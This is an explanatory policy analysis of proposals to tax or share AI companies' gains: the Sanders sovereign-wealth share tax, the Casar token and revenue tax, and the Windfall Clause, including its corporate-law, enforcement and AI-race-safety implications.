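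Many countries adopted excess profits taxes during the First World War, some at very high rates, which supports part of that argument. But each government could act alone because it was taxing profits within its own reach. The Trust's plan needs the agreement of the United States, which has the most to lose, and AI profits would make agreeing more expensive. The review due by 2029 will give other governments a chance to reopen the American exemption, though they accepted it when much less money was at stake.

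## Two bills in the US Congress: a tax paid in shares and a tax on AI sales

A tax on excess profits would raise nothing from OpenAI or Anthropic today, because both companies are losing money. But investors valued Anthropic at $1.5tn when it went public, and the two companies had combined revenue of $27bn in the third quarter of 2026. Two bills from the summer of 2026 would tax shares and sales instead. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sides with the Democrats, wants the government to take half the shares of every large AI company. Three Democrats in the House of Representatives want to tax AI sales at a rate that rises with unemployment.

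### Who would hand over shares

Sanders told the Senate that he wanted to tax the companies' stock rather than their profits, calling the stock "far more valuable", according to Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*. Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026) describes the plan as a 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* covers many more companies than those three. It applies to any corporation or partnership that takes in more than $200m a year from AI data centres, computing equipment for AI, advanced robotics or AI services. "AI services" means developing, distributing or selling a model whose training took at least 10²⁵ computing operations. Nvidia, which makes AI chips, would owe shares, and so would cloud companies that rent out AI data centres.

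A company with other businesses would have 90 days to separate its AI operations from them, and the tax would then apply only to the AI company. Microsoft would have to split its AI data centres from its office software, and SpaceX would have to separate from xAI. The separated company couldn't share directors or enter joint ventures with a business outside AI. Amazon would also have to give up its Anthropic shares if the rules are read literally, because no business outside AI could hold a covered company.

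This avoids yearly disputes over how much of a technology group's profit comes from AI. But there would be a single, much larger dispute over which assets, staff and debts belong in the AI company, and ninety days is very little time to settle it.

A company usually couldn't avoid the tax by moving abroad. The government would still treat it as American if its old shareholders kept more than half of it, unless it had substantial business in its new home country. A company that underpaid would face a penalty calculated as if the rate were 60%. The penalty for failing to file a return would be $1m, which is trivial for a company worth trillions.

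### Half the company or a third

A "50% tax on shares" could give the public either a third of a company or half of it. Suppose the imaginary company, worth $4tn in the ordinary year, has 10 billion shares at $400 each. If it issued new shares equal to half of those outstanding, the public would own 5 billion out of 15 billion, or a third. To give the public half, it would have to issue 10 billion new shares instead.

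| | New shares equal to half the old ones | New shares equal to all the old ones |
|---|---|---|
| Old shares | 10 billion | 10 billion |
| New shares for the public | 5 billion | 10 billion |
| Public's part of the company | 33.3% | 50% |
| Value of the public's shares | $1.33tn | $2tn |
| Price of each share | $267 | $200 |

The bill requires the second version. The Treasury must hold 50% of all shares immediately after the company pays, so the public would get $2tn.

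The company would pay no cash, and its business would at first be worth as much as before. Existing shareholders would lose half the value of their holdings. They include pension savers and the non-profit OpenAI Foundation as well as founders and venture capitalists.

The shares must be newly issued and match the company's existing mix of share classes. If a company has ordinary shares and a special class with ten votes each, the Treasury gets as many of each as the other shareholders hold. This stops founders from keeping control by handing over only shares with few votes. The bill overrides any limit in a company's charter on the number of shares it can issue.

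Sanders describes the tax as one-off, but whenever a company later issued shares to investors or staff, it would have to give the Treasury an equal number. That would make raising money by selling shares very expensive. Suppose the imaginary company, now half government-owned, sells $100bn of new shares to build data centres. It has to give the Treasury another $100bn of shares for nothing, so the share price falls unless the data centres are worth at least $200bn.

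If the company paid for the data centres out of its own profits, it would issue no shares. The Treasury, as half owner, would bear half the cost and receive half the gain, so the company would still gain from any project worth more than it cost. The matching rule would therefore do the most harm to young companies that can't yet fund themselves. They could borrow instead, but lenders are wary of companies that lose billions.

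### The votes and the money

A new Independent Commission for Democratic AI would hold the shares in a sovereign wealth fund, an investment fund that a government owns. The president would nominate the seven commissioners and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party, but the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House would draw up all the lists of candidates. Commissioners couldn't own shares in AI companies, and they couldn't work for one for five years after leaving.

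The commission would cast all the public's votes and elect as many directors as those votes allowed. With half the votes, it could block any decision that needs a majority, and it could pass one with the support of even a small shareholder. The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Its directors could pursue those goals "even where doing so conflicts with the financial interests of the company". The commission would have to publish its votes at least every three months.

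Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, according to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, an announcement from the senator's office. But the commission is not allowed to use its votes in a way that coordinates how rival companies compete. If it voted at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to delay their next models, a shareholder could argue that it had broken this rule. If it slowed only one of them, the others could take that company's customers.

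Sanders's office estimates that the fund would start with $7tn. It could distribute 5% of its value each year, or $350bn, which comes to a little over $1,000 for each of about 340 million Americans. The bill only authorises Congress to spend the money, so the payment isn't guaranteed, and Congress could choose to fund health care, education or housing instead.

It's also unclear where the cash would come from. At 5%, the public's $2tn stake in the imaginary company should yield $100bn a year. To pay that as a dividend, the company would also have to pay the other shareholders $100bn. The $200bn total is its entire pre-tax profit in the ordinary year. OpenAI and Anthropic have no profit to distribute.

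The fund could instead sell shares, which the bill allows but doesn't require. If it received no dividends and sold 5% of its holding every year, its stake in each company would shrink from 50% to about 30% within ten years. It would probably still be the largest shareholder, but it could no longer block decisions on its own.

According to the sponsor's summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if the companies lost value. The government would have put in no money of its own, but if share prices halved, the fund and its annual payments would halve too, perhaps just after Congress had come to rely on them.

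### The case for taking shares

The idea comes from two American law professors, Bearer-Friend and Polcz. Their article *Sharing the Algorithm*, in the *Columbia Journal of Tax Law*, proposed that AI companies make a one-time tax payment in shares. In a later essay, *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, they wrote that Sanders had put their idea into practice.

Part of their argument is that the government could collect shares now, whereas an income tax raises nothing until a company becomes profitable. The shares would be a claim on any future profits. A company short of cash could still pay, because issuing shares costs it almost nothing.

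Shares would also reduce the problem of profits moving abroad. If the imaginary company booked its profit in a country with no corporate tax, the US Treasury might collect little tax on it, but half of the profit would still belong to the public fund as half owner. Private investors would depend on the same profit, so they would also want it to reach shareholders. Only the country that holds the shares would benefit, so France or Kenya would get nothing from an American fund.

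Bearer-Friend and Polcz also see the tax as compensation. AI companies trained their models on the writing, images and conversations of a very large number of people. Most of these people could never prove in court what their contribution was worth, but a public stake would pay everyone at once. The settlement of a privacy lawsuit against the facial recognition company Clearview AI set a small precedent by giving the people the company had harmed a 23% stake in it.

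Their tax differs from a cash tax mainly because the shares carry votes. Public directors could see internal information and object to a decision before the company carried it out, whereas regulators often act afterwards. Bearer-Friend and Polcz accept that a fund with social goals may earn less than a private investor would. They point to public pension funds, which balance several aims and tend to earn lower returns than private funds.

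But the two professors did "not envision a controlling interest", and they wrote that the tax should be one-off partly because even a low annual rate would eventually add up to control. They left the rate to politicians, who would have to weigh the public's influence and income against the investment the tax drove away. Sanders chose half the company, which is just short of a majority.

### Would it be constitutional?

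The American government can tax property without compensating the owner, but if it takes property for public use, the Constitution requires it to pay a fair price. If courts decided that the Sanders bill was a taking, the government would have to pay $2tn for $2tn of shares in the imaginary company, which would defeat the bill's purpose.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that shareholders would keep all their existing shares, and that issuing new ones would only reduce the value of those shares. They also cite a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. The Court treated the shells as ordinary articles of commerce, and the professors think company shares belong in the same category.

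The comparison is weaker than it sounds. One test courts have used is whether the government demands something interchangeable, like money, or one specific thing. Publicly traded shares are close to cash, but no court has decided whether they count as interchangeable, and OpenAI's shares don't trade publicly. Shares also carry the power to elect directors, which oyster shells don't.

Courts also look at who pays. A tax usually applies to a broad group with something in common and funds government in general, while a taking singles out particular owners or property for a particular use. The bill looks like a tax because it covers every company that meets its definition. But it requires one specific kind of property and puts it in a dedicated fund, which is closer to a taking.

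Opponents could also argue that the tax is a "direct tax", which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. A state with a tenth of the country's people would have to bear a tenth of the tax, even if it had no AI companies. That would be unworkable, so the bill calls the tax an excise on AI activity, a kind of tax the rule doesn't cover. Bearer-Friend and Polcz concede that in economic terms people will probably see it as a property tax, but reply that the scope of the rule is far from settled and that billionaires would challenge any new tax that cost them money.

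No court has ruled on a federal tax like this one. The oyster case shows that a government can collect a tax in something other than money, but it doesn't settle whether Congress can demand half of a company.

### Valuation

Taxes on wealth usually lead to disputes over what an asset is worth, especially if nobody trades it. A tax paid in shares largely avoids these disputes because the government takes half of the shares whether the company is worth $4tn or $400bn, so the company gains nothing by claiming to be worth less.

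The problem arises again when the fund pays out 5% of its value, because that amount depends on what its shares are worth. The Treasury would use market prices where they exist and otherwise recent transactions or appraisals, which it would have to update at least once a year. If a few investors bought a small stake in a private AI company at an optimistic price, they could raise the official value of the public's half by hundreds of billions of dollars.

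Splitting up the technology groups creates another way to avoid the tax. Bearer-Friend and Polcz considered a version in which each group moved its AI into a new company and handed over shares in that company. They warned that groups could manipulate the value of those shares, partly because no outside shareholders would be monitoring them. The Sanders bill prevents the most obvious manipulation by making the AI company fully independent, but a group could still burden the company with debt before the separation.

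The $7tn estimate assumes that current prices would hold, but those prices reflect what investors expect a profit-seeking company to earn. If investors expected a half-public company to earn a quarter less, the imaginary company might be worth $3tn, and the public would get $1.5tn.

### Investment and the government's two roles

Like Britain's 1997 windfall tax, a surprise tax on existing shares would not change past decisions. But the Sanders bill would also apply to every company that later passed the $200m threshold, and those companies' investors would expect the tax.

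The share tax could deter investment in risky ventures, such as the earlier example that cost $100m and had a one-in-five chance of paying back $600m. If success meant giving up half the company, its investors would get back $300m at best and $60m on average, so nobody would fund it. An excess profits tax at least exempts the normal return, whereas the share tax takes half of everything, including the investors' original capital.

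The threshold makes this worse. A company worth $3bn with AI revenue of $199m would owe nothing, but another $2m of that revenue would cost its owners $1.5bn. Many companies would stop growing or sell themselves to larger ones. In *An End to AI Competition?*, the American Action Forum expects the tax to reach well beyond the leading developers.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz accept that investment would fall and that public directors might delay some projects. They think demand for AI shares is probably strong enough to survive a tax, and they worry more about the harm AI is already doing than about slower progress. They also note that the Chinese developer DeepSeek made an important advance in a country where the state has more say over private companies. These arguments are more persuasive for the minority stake they originally proposed than for half of every company.

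Critics on the right object mostly to the votes. The libertarian magazine Reason, in *Bernie Sanders proposes AI tax to give everyone $1,000 a month* (2026), argues that the fund would fail because a company whose directors act against its financial interests can hardly stay profitable. This is overstated, since a company can give up some profit for safety and still make plenty. But there is a real conflict, because every dollar of profit the commission gave up would eventually reduce the payments, and voters might come to prefer the payments to safety.

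Leddy reports a different conflict, raised by Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The government buys from, taxes and investigates AI companies and can prosecute them, and DeHaven doubts that it could do so neutrally if it also owned shares in them. If a regulator fined the imaginary company $10bn, for example, half of the cost would fall on the public's shares. DeHaven adds that Norway and Alaska built their funds from oil revenue that their governments already had a right to. Sanders answers that AI is a public resource too, because it came from humanity's collective knowledge.

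A milder alternative is for companies to give up shares voluntarily. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Sanders that the public should own part of AI companies, but not half. According to Bearer-Friend and Polcz, President Trump and Altman then indicated that the administration was working on a voluntary arrangement. The two professors fear that companies would offer non-voting shares in return for lighter regulation, and that a later administration could undo the deal. The free-market R Street Institute opposes the voluntary plans as well, in *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence*.

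### A tax on AI sales that rises with unemployment

Representatives Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) on 6 August. It would tax AI sales and spend the money on jobs for people who might otherwise be out of work.

AI developers process text in small units called tokens, each about the length of a short word, and charge business customers by the token. Under the bill, a developer would pay either 2% of the market value of the tokens it processes or 3% of its revenue from AI services, whichever is larger. That revenue would include certain deals with affiliated companies.

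Most companies would owe more under the revenue calculation. The token calculation matters when a company gives away a lot of AI. Suppose a company sells $100m of AI services and also runs a free chatbot, and all the tokens it processes would sell for $200m. The tax on its revenue would be $3m and the tax on its tokens $4m, so it would owe $4m.

Those rates apply as long as unemployment is 5% or less, and they rise if it goes higher. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, the unemployment measure is U-4, which counts people who have given up looking for work as well as the officially unemployed. The Treasury could suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency.

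U-4 doesn't show why people lost their jobs. In a recession like the one in 2008, AI companies would face a higher tax rate even if AI had nothing to do with the layoffs. U-4 would also leave out people who lost good jobs to AI and took worse ones, and those who retired early.

The bill treats open-weight models differently, because anyone can download and run them without paying the developer. According to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026), the company using the model would pay the tax, but only if it used the model to reduce its workforce costs. That would be hard to prove against an employer that simply stopped hiring. Some employers would presumably switch to open-weight models to avoid the tax.

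All the revenue would go to a new Work Protection Administration in the Department of Labor. The agency would give grants to states, local governments, tribes, schools and non-profits to hire people in 17 fields, including child care, housing and infrastructure. The jobs would have to be full-time, with health insurance and at least 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. Up to a fifth of the money each year could pay for training.

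If all of the imaginary company's revenue came from AI, it would owe at least $15bn in the ordinary year and $180bn in the extreme year. A job with those benefits might cost $80,000 a year, so $15bn would pay for about 190,000 of them. If unemployment rose by one percentage point, about another 1.7 million Americans would be out of work. The tax rate or AI sales would have to rise a lot before the programme could employ most of them.

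### Taxing sales when there is no profit

A tax on sales doesn't depend on a company's costs. At 3%, it would take 7.5% of the imaginary company's profit, because the company keeps 40 cents of every dollar of revenue. A company that kept 10 cents would lose 30% of its profit. Anthropic would have owed about $510m on its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Unless it had raised its prices, the tax would have almost doubled its operating loss.

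The tax would also miss most of the large profits that AI companies make today. Nvidia's chips aren't AI models, so the tax wouldn't apply to its chip sales. The Sanders bill and a general tax on excess profits would both cover Nvidia.

Developers would try to pass the cost on to their customers, many of whom are businesses that use AI to produce something else. Economists object to taxing such inputs because the tax changes how companies produce things, and the economy then produces less from the same resources. In 1971 Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed that, under certain assumptions, a government should tax what consumers buy but not what businesses use to make it.

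The tax can also pile up along a supply chain. Suppose a developer sells access to its model for $100, and another company adapts the model and resells it for $150. If both sales are taxable and the second company gets no credit for tax already paid, the government collects $3 and then $4.50, a total of 5% of the final price even though the tax rate is 3%. A value-added tax avoids this by letting businesses reclaim the tax on what they buy.

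The tax would also make AI more expensive where it helps workers. A hospital would pay more for software that reduces its nurses' paperwork, just as a call centre would for software that replaces its staff. Tracy Gordon and Elena Patel, whose budget work the first section discussed, warn that a tax on AI "would likely do far less than its supporters hope". Thomson Reuters reports that they expect it to slow the adoption of AI without raising enough to fix the national debt.

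Supporters answer that the tax system already distorts the choice between people and machines. The labour-law blog OnLabor calls the price of a token "the wage paid for machine labor" and notes that employers pay payroll tax on human wages but not on AI. Employers can deduct both wages and AI subscriptions from their taxable income, so payroll tax is the main difference in how the two are taxed.

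That difference can lead an employer to replace a worker with AI even when the worker would be cheaper without payroll tax. An employer who pays a worker $50,000 also owes $3,825 in payroll tax, for a total of $53,825, so switching to an AI service that does the same work for $52,000 saves money. The bill's 3% tax would raise the price of the service only to $53,560, so the employer would still choose the AI. Cutting payroll tax would remove the distortion more directly, but the government would then need to find the revenue elsewhere.

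Casar argues in The American Prospect that the tax would be practical because AI companies already track how many tokens their customers use. Sales are also harder to hide than profits, and the government would start collecting right away. Osmonbekov reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested a 3% tax on revenue from AI models as a "reasonable solution to the problem", while admitting that it was against his own economic interest.

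Casar also wants the tax to slow job losses, so it is meant to discourage the use of AI, though an economist may object to that effect. This conflicts with the goal of funding the jobs programme, because the tax raises less revenue when employers avoid it by keeping workers on.

A bigger weakness is that AI may become very cheap. If an AI service that cost $5,000 a year replaced a worker whose $100,000 salary yielded $30,000 in tax, a 3% tax would recover $150 of that. Most of the gain would go to the employer or its customers, and a tax on AI sales wouldn't apply to it. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports the bill, says the tax will raise little if AI doesn't replace millions of workers. If AI is cheap enough, the tax could raise little even if AI does replace them.

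### Where the bills stand

Other members of Congress have proposed raising taxes on data centres. Senator Mark Warner has a bill to end their immediate write-offs, and Senator Ron Wyden has proposed doing the same and taxing their operators' gross receipts, according to Thomson Reuters. Representative Andrea Salinas would charge data centres one cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity, which she expects to raise $1.76bn a year. A bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would instead give companies a tax credit for training their workers to use AI.

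By early December 2026, neither chamber had voted on the Sanders bill or the House bill. In June, Roll Call judged the Sanders bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress (*Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). The House bill went to the Education and Workforce Committee and the Ways and Means Committee, and gained one more sponsor, Ro Khanna, in August. Both bills will expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their supporters will have to reintroduce them.

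## A contract to donate extreme profits: the Windfall Clause

Both bills in Congress would compel companies to share their gains. A company could instead bind itself in advance, for example by signing a Windfall Clause. The idea comes from *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a "common good principle" that anyone who builds machines far more intelligent than people should do so for the benefit of all humanity. A company could honour the principle by paying its shareholders as usual up to a very high ceiling, perhaps a trillion dollars of profit a year, and sharing everything above that among all people. Bostrom expected the promise to cost companies practically nothing, because any one of them was extremely unlikely to reach the ceiling.

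In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) developed this into a proposal for a binding contract. They wrote the paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford University, and OpenAI was among their funders. They present the contract as one option among several and say they are not very confident that companies should adopt it.

### The contract and its brackets

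The company that makes the promise, called the signatory, gives money to the other party, the distributor, which spends it or passes it on. A schedule called the windfall function sets how much the signatory owes each year based on its profit. Profit is measured before income tax and across the whole corporate group, so a company can't reduce what it owes by moving profit to a subsidiary.

A shorter version of the proposal, *The Windfall Clause* (2019), defines a windfall as profit that a company could not earn without a transformative breakthrough in AI. The windfall function depends only on the size of the profit, which is much easier to check than its cause. The table applies the illustrative brackets to the imaginary company, assuming a gross world product (GWP) of $120tn.

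| Profit as a share of GWP | Profit in dollars | Rate | Owed, ordinary year | Owed, extreme year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120bn | 0% | $0 | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120bn to $1.2tn | 1% | $0.8bn | $10.8bn |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2tn to $12tn | 20% | – | $240bn |
| Above 10% | Above $12tn | 50% | – | – |
| Total | | | $0.8bn | $250.8bn |

Each rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket, as with income tax. The company would donate 0.4% of its profit in the ordinary year and about 10% in the extreme year. Under Bostrom's trillion-dollar ceiling, it would give away $1.4tn of its $2.4tn profit.

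O'Keefe and colleagues expect others to improve on these numbers. Their six requirements for any windfall function include transparency, so that outsiders can check what a company owes, and sensitivity to scale, because a trillion dollars would be a smaller windfall in a much richer world. The function should also raise enough money to help with the problems an AI windfall might cause. Finally, it should include a pre-windfall commitment, a small payment due well before profits become extreme. Such payments give both sides practice and make it harder for the company to argue later that it never intended a binding promise.

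The function should also ensure that a company always gains by earning more. Bostrom's version doesn't do this, because shareholders would keep nothing above the ceiling. Finally, the function should leave signatories able to compete with companies that haven't signed.

Because the Clause measures each company's profit against GWP, it raises large sums only if a single company captures an extraordinary part of the world's income. If AI doubled the world economy to $240tn, a company with a profit of $2.4tn would owe $21.6bn instead of $250.8bn, since its profit would be only 1% of GWP. The total also shrinks if several companies share the windfall. Four companies that earned $600bn each would owe $4.8bn apiece, or $19.2bn altogether.

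### Companies already past the first threshold

When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote their paper, the oil producer Saudi Aramco was the only company with enough profit to owe anything under the clause. Apple, the most profitable technology company in 2018, made a profit equal to about 0.06% of gross world product (GWP).

Nvidia has now passed the first threshold. Its operating profit in the latest quarter was $77.5bn, and Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports that the company expects revenue of about $130bn next quarter. At the same margin, that would bring another $87bn in operating profit. Those two quarters would put its profit for the financial year above $120bn even if it had only broken even in the first half. Four quarters like the latest would bring $310bn, or 0.26% of GWP, and a signatory with that profit would owe $1.9bn.

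Four quarters like Microsoft's latest would mean an operating profit of $184bn and a payment of about $640m. On the same basis, Alphabet's operating profit would be $162bn and its payment about $420m. But the Clause applies to profit before tax, which includes the losses on Alphabet's shareholdings. Subtracting those losses lowers its annual profit to about $128bn and the payment to less than $80m.

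The 20% bracket is still far away. It starts at $1.2tn, nearly four times Nvidia's current annual pace.

### Who would receive the money

O'Keefe and colleagues sketch three organizations that could distribute the donated profits. A Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund would employ experts to find the projects that do the most good for the money. A Windfall Trust, which is not the non-profit of the same name, would make every living person an equal beneficiary. An AI for Good Fund would pay teams of specialists to apply AI to the United Nations' development goals.

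The $250.8bn from the extreme year would come to roughly $30 per person if divided equally among about 8.3 billion people. O'Keefe and colleagues would not rely on cash payments alone, citing evidence that some health programmes, such as malaria prevention, do more good per dollar.

A fund that large would attract corruption and political pressure. The proposed safeguards include recruiting managers from different countries, stopping them from approving grants that mainly benefit their own countries, and limiting the size of any one grant. The fund's charter could also give an outside party the right to monitor the managers and sue them if they misused the money. For most American charities, only a state's attorney general can do that, and attorneys general have little incentive to do so.

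### Why American company law permits the promise

Directors of an American company must act in its interests, so shareholders might object to a promise to give away hundreds of billions of dollars. O'Keefe and colleagues focus on the law of Delaware, where many large American corporations are registered. Courts there rarely second-guess directors' business decisions, and they accept that a gift can benefit a company by creating goodwill.

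A gift must still be reasonable in size. As a guide, Delaware courts have used the federal limit on tax deductions for corporate giving, which was 10% of taxable income when O'Keefe and colleagues wrote. In the only Delaware case on this question, the two sides disagreed over whether a company's gift to a museum was 7% of its net income or at least 15%. The court approved the gift without settling the dispute. The imaginary company's donation in the extreme year would be about 10% of its profit before tax, but a company that earned 10% of GWP would owe 18%.

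O'Keefe and colleagues reply that courts should judge the promise by what it was expected to cost on the day the company signed. They compare the promise to share options. In 2005, investors valued Facebook at $100m. Later that year, the company gave Mark Zuckerberg options that eventually brought in a net $5.3bn before tax. The award looks absurd in hindsight, but it was probably reasonable at the time.

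"The Windfall Clause: Distributing the Benefits of AI for the Common Good" gives the example of a company with a 1% chance of earning $5tn a year from 2060 onwards. If it did, it would owe $488bn a year under the clause. By the paper's estimate, after discounting for the wait and the low probability, the promise would cost $649m in today's terms, about 57% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. The paper's formula multiplies by 0.9 for each year of waiting. The usual method for a 10% discount rate is to divide by 1.1 for each year, which gives a cost of about $1.1bn, still a small sum for a technology giant.

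In return, the company might find it easier to recruit researchers, win over customers and avoid hostile regulation. One study that O'Keefe and colleagues cite found that companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than those with a poor one. A promise about 2060 probably wouldn't save a company that much. The political benefit has a loose precedent. In 1946 a Belgian mining company, which had made huge profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb and feared nationalisation, offered the colonial government of the Congo a large cheque for social welfare. The governor refused it to avoid drawing attention to how much the company had made.

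Under Delaware law, shareholders would normally have only three years from the company's signing of the clause to object, even if the first large payment was decades away.

### Easiest to sign when a windfall looks unlikely

The legal argument depends on the promise being cheap, which it is only while a windfall seems remote. Suppose the imaginary company has a 1% chance of reaching its extreme profits in 40 years and sustaining them. At a discount rate of 10%, promising $250.8bn a year from then on costs it about $0.6bn today. If it has a 10% chance of reaching them in five years, the same promise costs about $171bn. Directors could defend spending $0.6bn on goodwill, but shareholders would have a much better case against spending $171bn.

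O'Keefe and colleagues recognise this and write that "the clock is ticking". They also point out that a company's willingness to sign should fall as its chance of a windfall rises, so a signature is mild evidence that the company doesn't expect to pay. The Clause will therefore probably attract the companies least likely to earn a windfall, unless the eventual winner signs before it knows it will win.

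It may not be too late by that standard. At 20 times annual profit, Anthropic's $1.5tn valuation would require profits of $75bn a year, which is below the Clause's first threshold. Judging by the share price alone, Anthropic's directors could still argue that profits of $1.2tn a year are unlikely, though they may know more about its prospects than the market does.

### Would the Clause make companies more careful?

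O'Keefe and colleagues designed the Clause to share wealth. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) examine whether the Clause could also reduce the risk of a disaster. They add it to a mathematical model of an AI race that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016.

Each company in the model has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a company down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The company with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the probability that no disaster follows. A disaster gives every company a payoff of 0. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 minus the "enmity", which measures how much companies dislike a rival winning. At an enmity of 0 they don't mind who wins, and at 1 they consider losing as bad as a disaster.

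Suppose the enmity is 0.5 and the leader's capability is 0.2 ahead of its only rival's. If the leader chose full safety, the rival could overtake it by choosing a safety level just below 0.8, which would be worth almost 0.8 to the rival, compared with 0.5 for losing safely. The leader therefore has to lower its safety to 0.4, where overtaking stops being worthwhile. To overtake, the rival would then have to drop to 0.2, for a 20% chance of a prize worth 1. If it lets the leader win, it has a 40% chance of an outcome worth 0.5. Both are worth 0.2, so the rival gains nothing by overtaking, but the chance of disaster is now 60%. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

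The Clause narrows the gap between winning and losing because the winner keeps less and the losers value at least some of what the donated money does. The table continues the example, assuming that every company values a donated dollar at 80 cents. The figures follow from Bova and colleagues' formulas.

| Share of the prize pledged | Chance of avoiding disaster | Value to the winner | Value to the loser |
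|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 44% | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| 50% | 72% | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| About 65% | 100% | 0.87 | 0.70 |

Even the winner gains from the pledge, because it is more likely to live to enjoy what it keeps.

Companies may have to decide whether to join before they know who is ahead. With two companies and typical settings, the average risk of disaster without a Clause is 23%. A pledge of the entire prize removes that risk, and both companies expect to gain from it if they value a donated dollar at 58 cents or more. Companies gain more from joining when the race is more dangerous. With five companies, the risk without a Clause rises to 45%, and they would join even if they valued a donated dollar at 33 cents.

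Bova and colleagues also conclude that companies would rarely want to leave once they learned who was ahead. But their equations imply that a company whose lead is at least as large as the enmity would choose full safety anyway, so the Clause only costs it money. With the same typical settings, the leader is this far ahead 56% of the time when there are two companies and 24% of the time when there are five. A company with such a large lead has the least reason to keep the promise, even though it is the most likely to receive the windfall.

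The encouraging results depend on the strong assumptions that a single company wins everything, that it must slow down to avoid risking a disaster, and that a disaster hurts every company equally. If the harm fell mainly on outsiders, a safer race would be worth less to the companies. The winner also has to keep its promise, and the pledge has to be large to make much difference. O'Keefe and colleagues' brackets take about 10% of the imaginary company's profit in the extreme year, and in the example a pledge of that size raises the chance of avoiding disaster only from 40% to 44%.

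Every competitor also has to sign. Bova and colleagues suggest a contract that takes effect only once all of them have signed, so that no company is bound while a rival stays out. But one refusal, perhaps by a company in another country, would then keep it from taking effect.

A deal among all the leading developers could also raise problems under competition law. John Bridge, then a law student, examined the British rules in *England & Wales & Windfalls*, a post on an online forum. If companies urged one another to sign, the regulator could treat the result as an illegal understanding between competitors. The contracts would then be void, and the companies could face fines of up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. Bridge considers this unlikely but advises signatories not to publicise the Clause heavily, which conflicts with one of the main reasons to sign, good publicity.

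### Investors may prefer companies that haven't signed

If some developers sign and others don't, investors can put their money into the ones that would keep all their profit. O'Keefe and colleagues take this worry seriously because a less public-spirited company could then win. They write that the Clause may not be worth pursuing if it can't avoid creating perverse incentives.

The handicap is modest for a company with plenty of other business. If the promise costs the imaginary company $171bn, as in the example of a 10% chance in five years, its value falls from $4tn to about $3.83tn. To raise $100bn, it would have to sell new investors 2.5% of the company instead of 2.4%. A start-up that would be worth something only if it made extreme profits would suffer more, since the Clause would take a tenth or more of everything its investors hoped for. Like other levies on profit, the Clause could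 also discourage risky new projects at a company already in the upper brackets.

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that signatories could pay in shares, or in contingent convertible bonds, which turn into shares only if a particular event occurs, in this case extreme profits. The company could then sell new investors a special class of shares whose claim on the windfall ranks ahead of the distributor's.

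This helps less than it seems to. Donating $1bn of new shares costs existing shareholders about as much as selling those shares and donating the cash. Ranking ahead of the distributor matters most when the firm can't pay everyone, which is unlikely in a year of extreme profits.

New investors would be fully protected only if the Clause didn't apply to their part of the profit, but that would create a large loophole. If a start-up signed when it had 10 million shares and later issued 90 million exempt ones, the Clause would cover only a tenth of its profit, and a payment of $250.8bn would shrink to about $25bn. AI developers raise so much money from new investors that this could easily happen without any intention to cheat.

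### What a court could do about a broken promise

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the Clause would bind a company under American law. If the distributor promised something in return, such as publicising the company's generosity, the Clause would be an ordinary contract. American courts also tend to enforce promises to charities even when the donor gets nothing in return, though some states require that somebody has acted in reliance on the promise.

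If a signatory earned $2.4tn and refused to pay, the distributor could sue for $250.8bn, using the company's accounts as evidence. It would be much harder to act against a company that broke its promise before the profits arrived. In *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, another forum post, Bridge explains why this is so under English law.

The standard remedy for a broken contract is damages, which should leave the injured party as well off as if the other side had kept its word. When the loss depends on future events, the court estimates their likelihood, but it awards nothing for what it considers "remote speculation". Until a company actually earns more than 1% of the world's output, a judge might well consider the prospect too speculative to justify damages.

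The company could avoid paying by selling its technology before anyone else knew what it was worth. O'Keefe and colleagues think a sale would be pointless because the price would count as profit. This is true if the price reflects what the technology is worth. A company that sold its AI business for a $4tn profit would owe about $571bn. But if it sold the business early for $100bn and had no other profit, it would owe nothing. A buyer that hadn't signed the Clause would owe nothing either, even if it went on to earn trillions.

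Bridge describes a version in which the shareholders keep the windfall. A major shareholder privately believes that one division has an 80% chance of triggering the Clause. The company sells that division to a company that hasn't signed, takes payment in the buyer's shares, and distributes those shares to its own shareholders. To get the sale reversed, the distributor would have to prove what the division was worth, that this was enough to trigger the Clause, that the seller had acted deliberately or negligently, and that the buyer had acted in bad faith. English courts won't force a company to break a contract with a buyer that acted in good faith.

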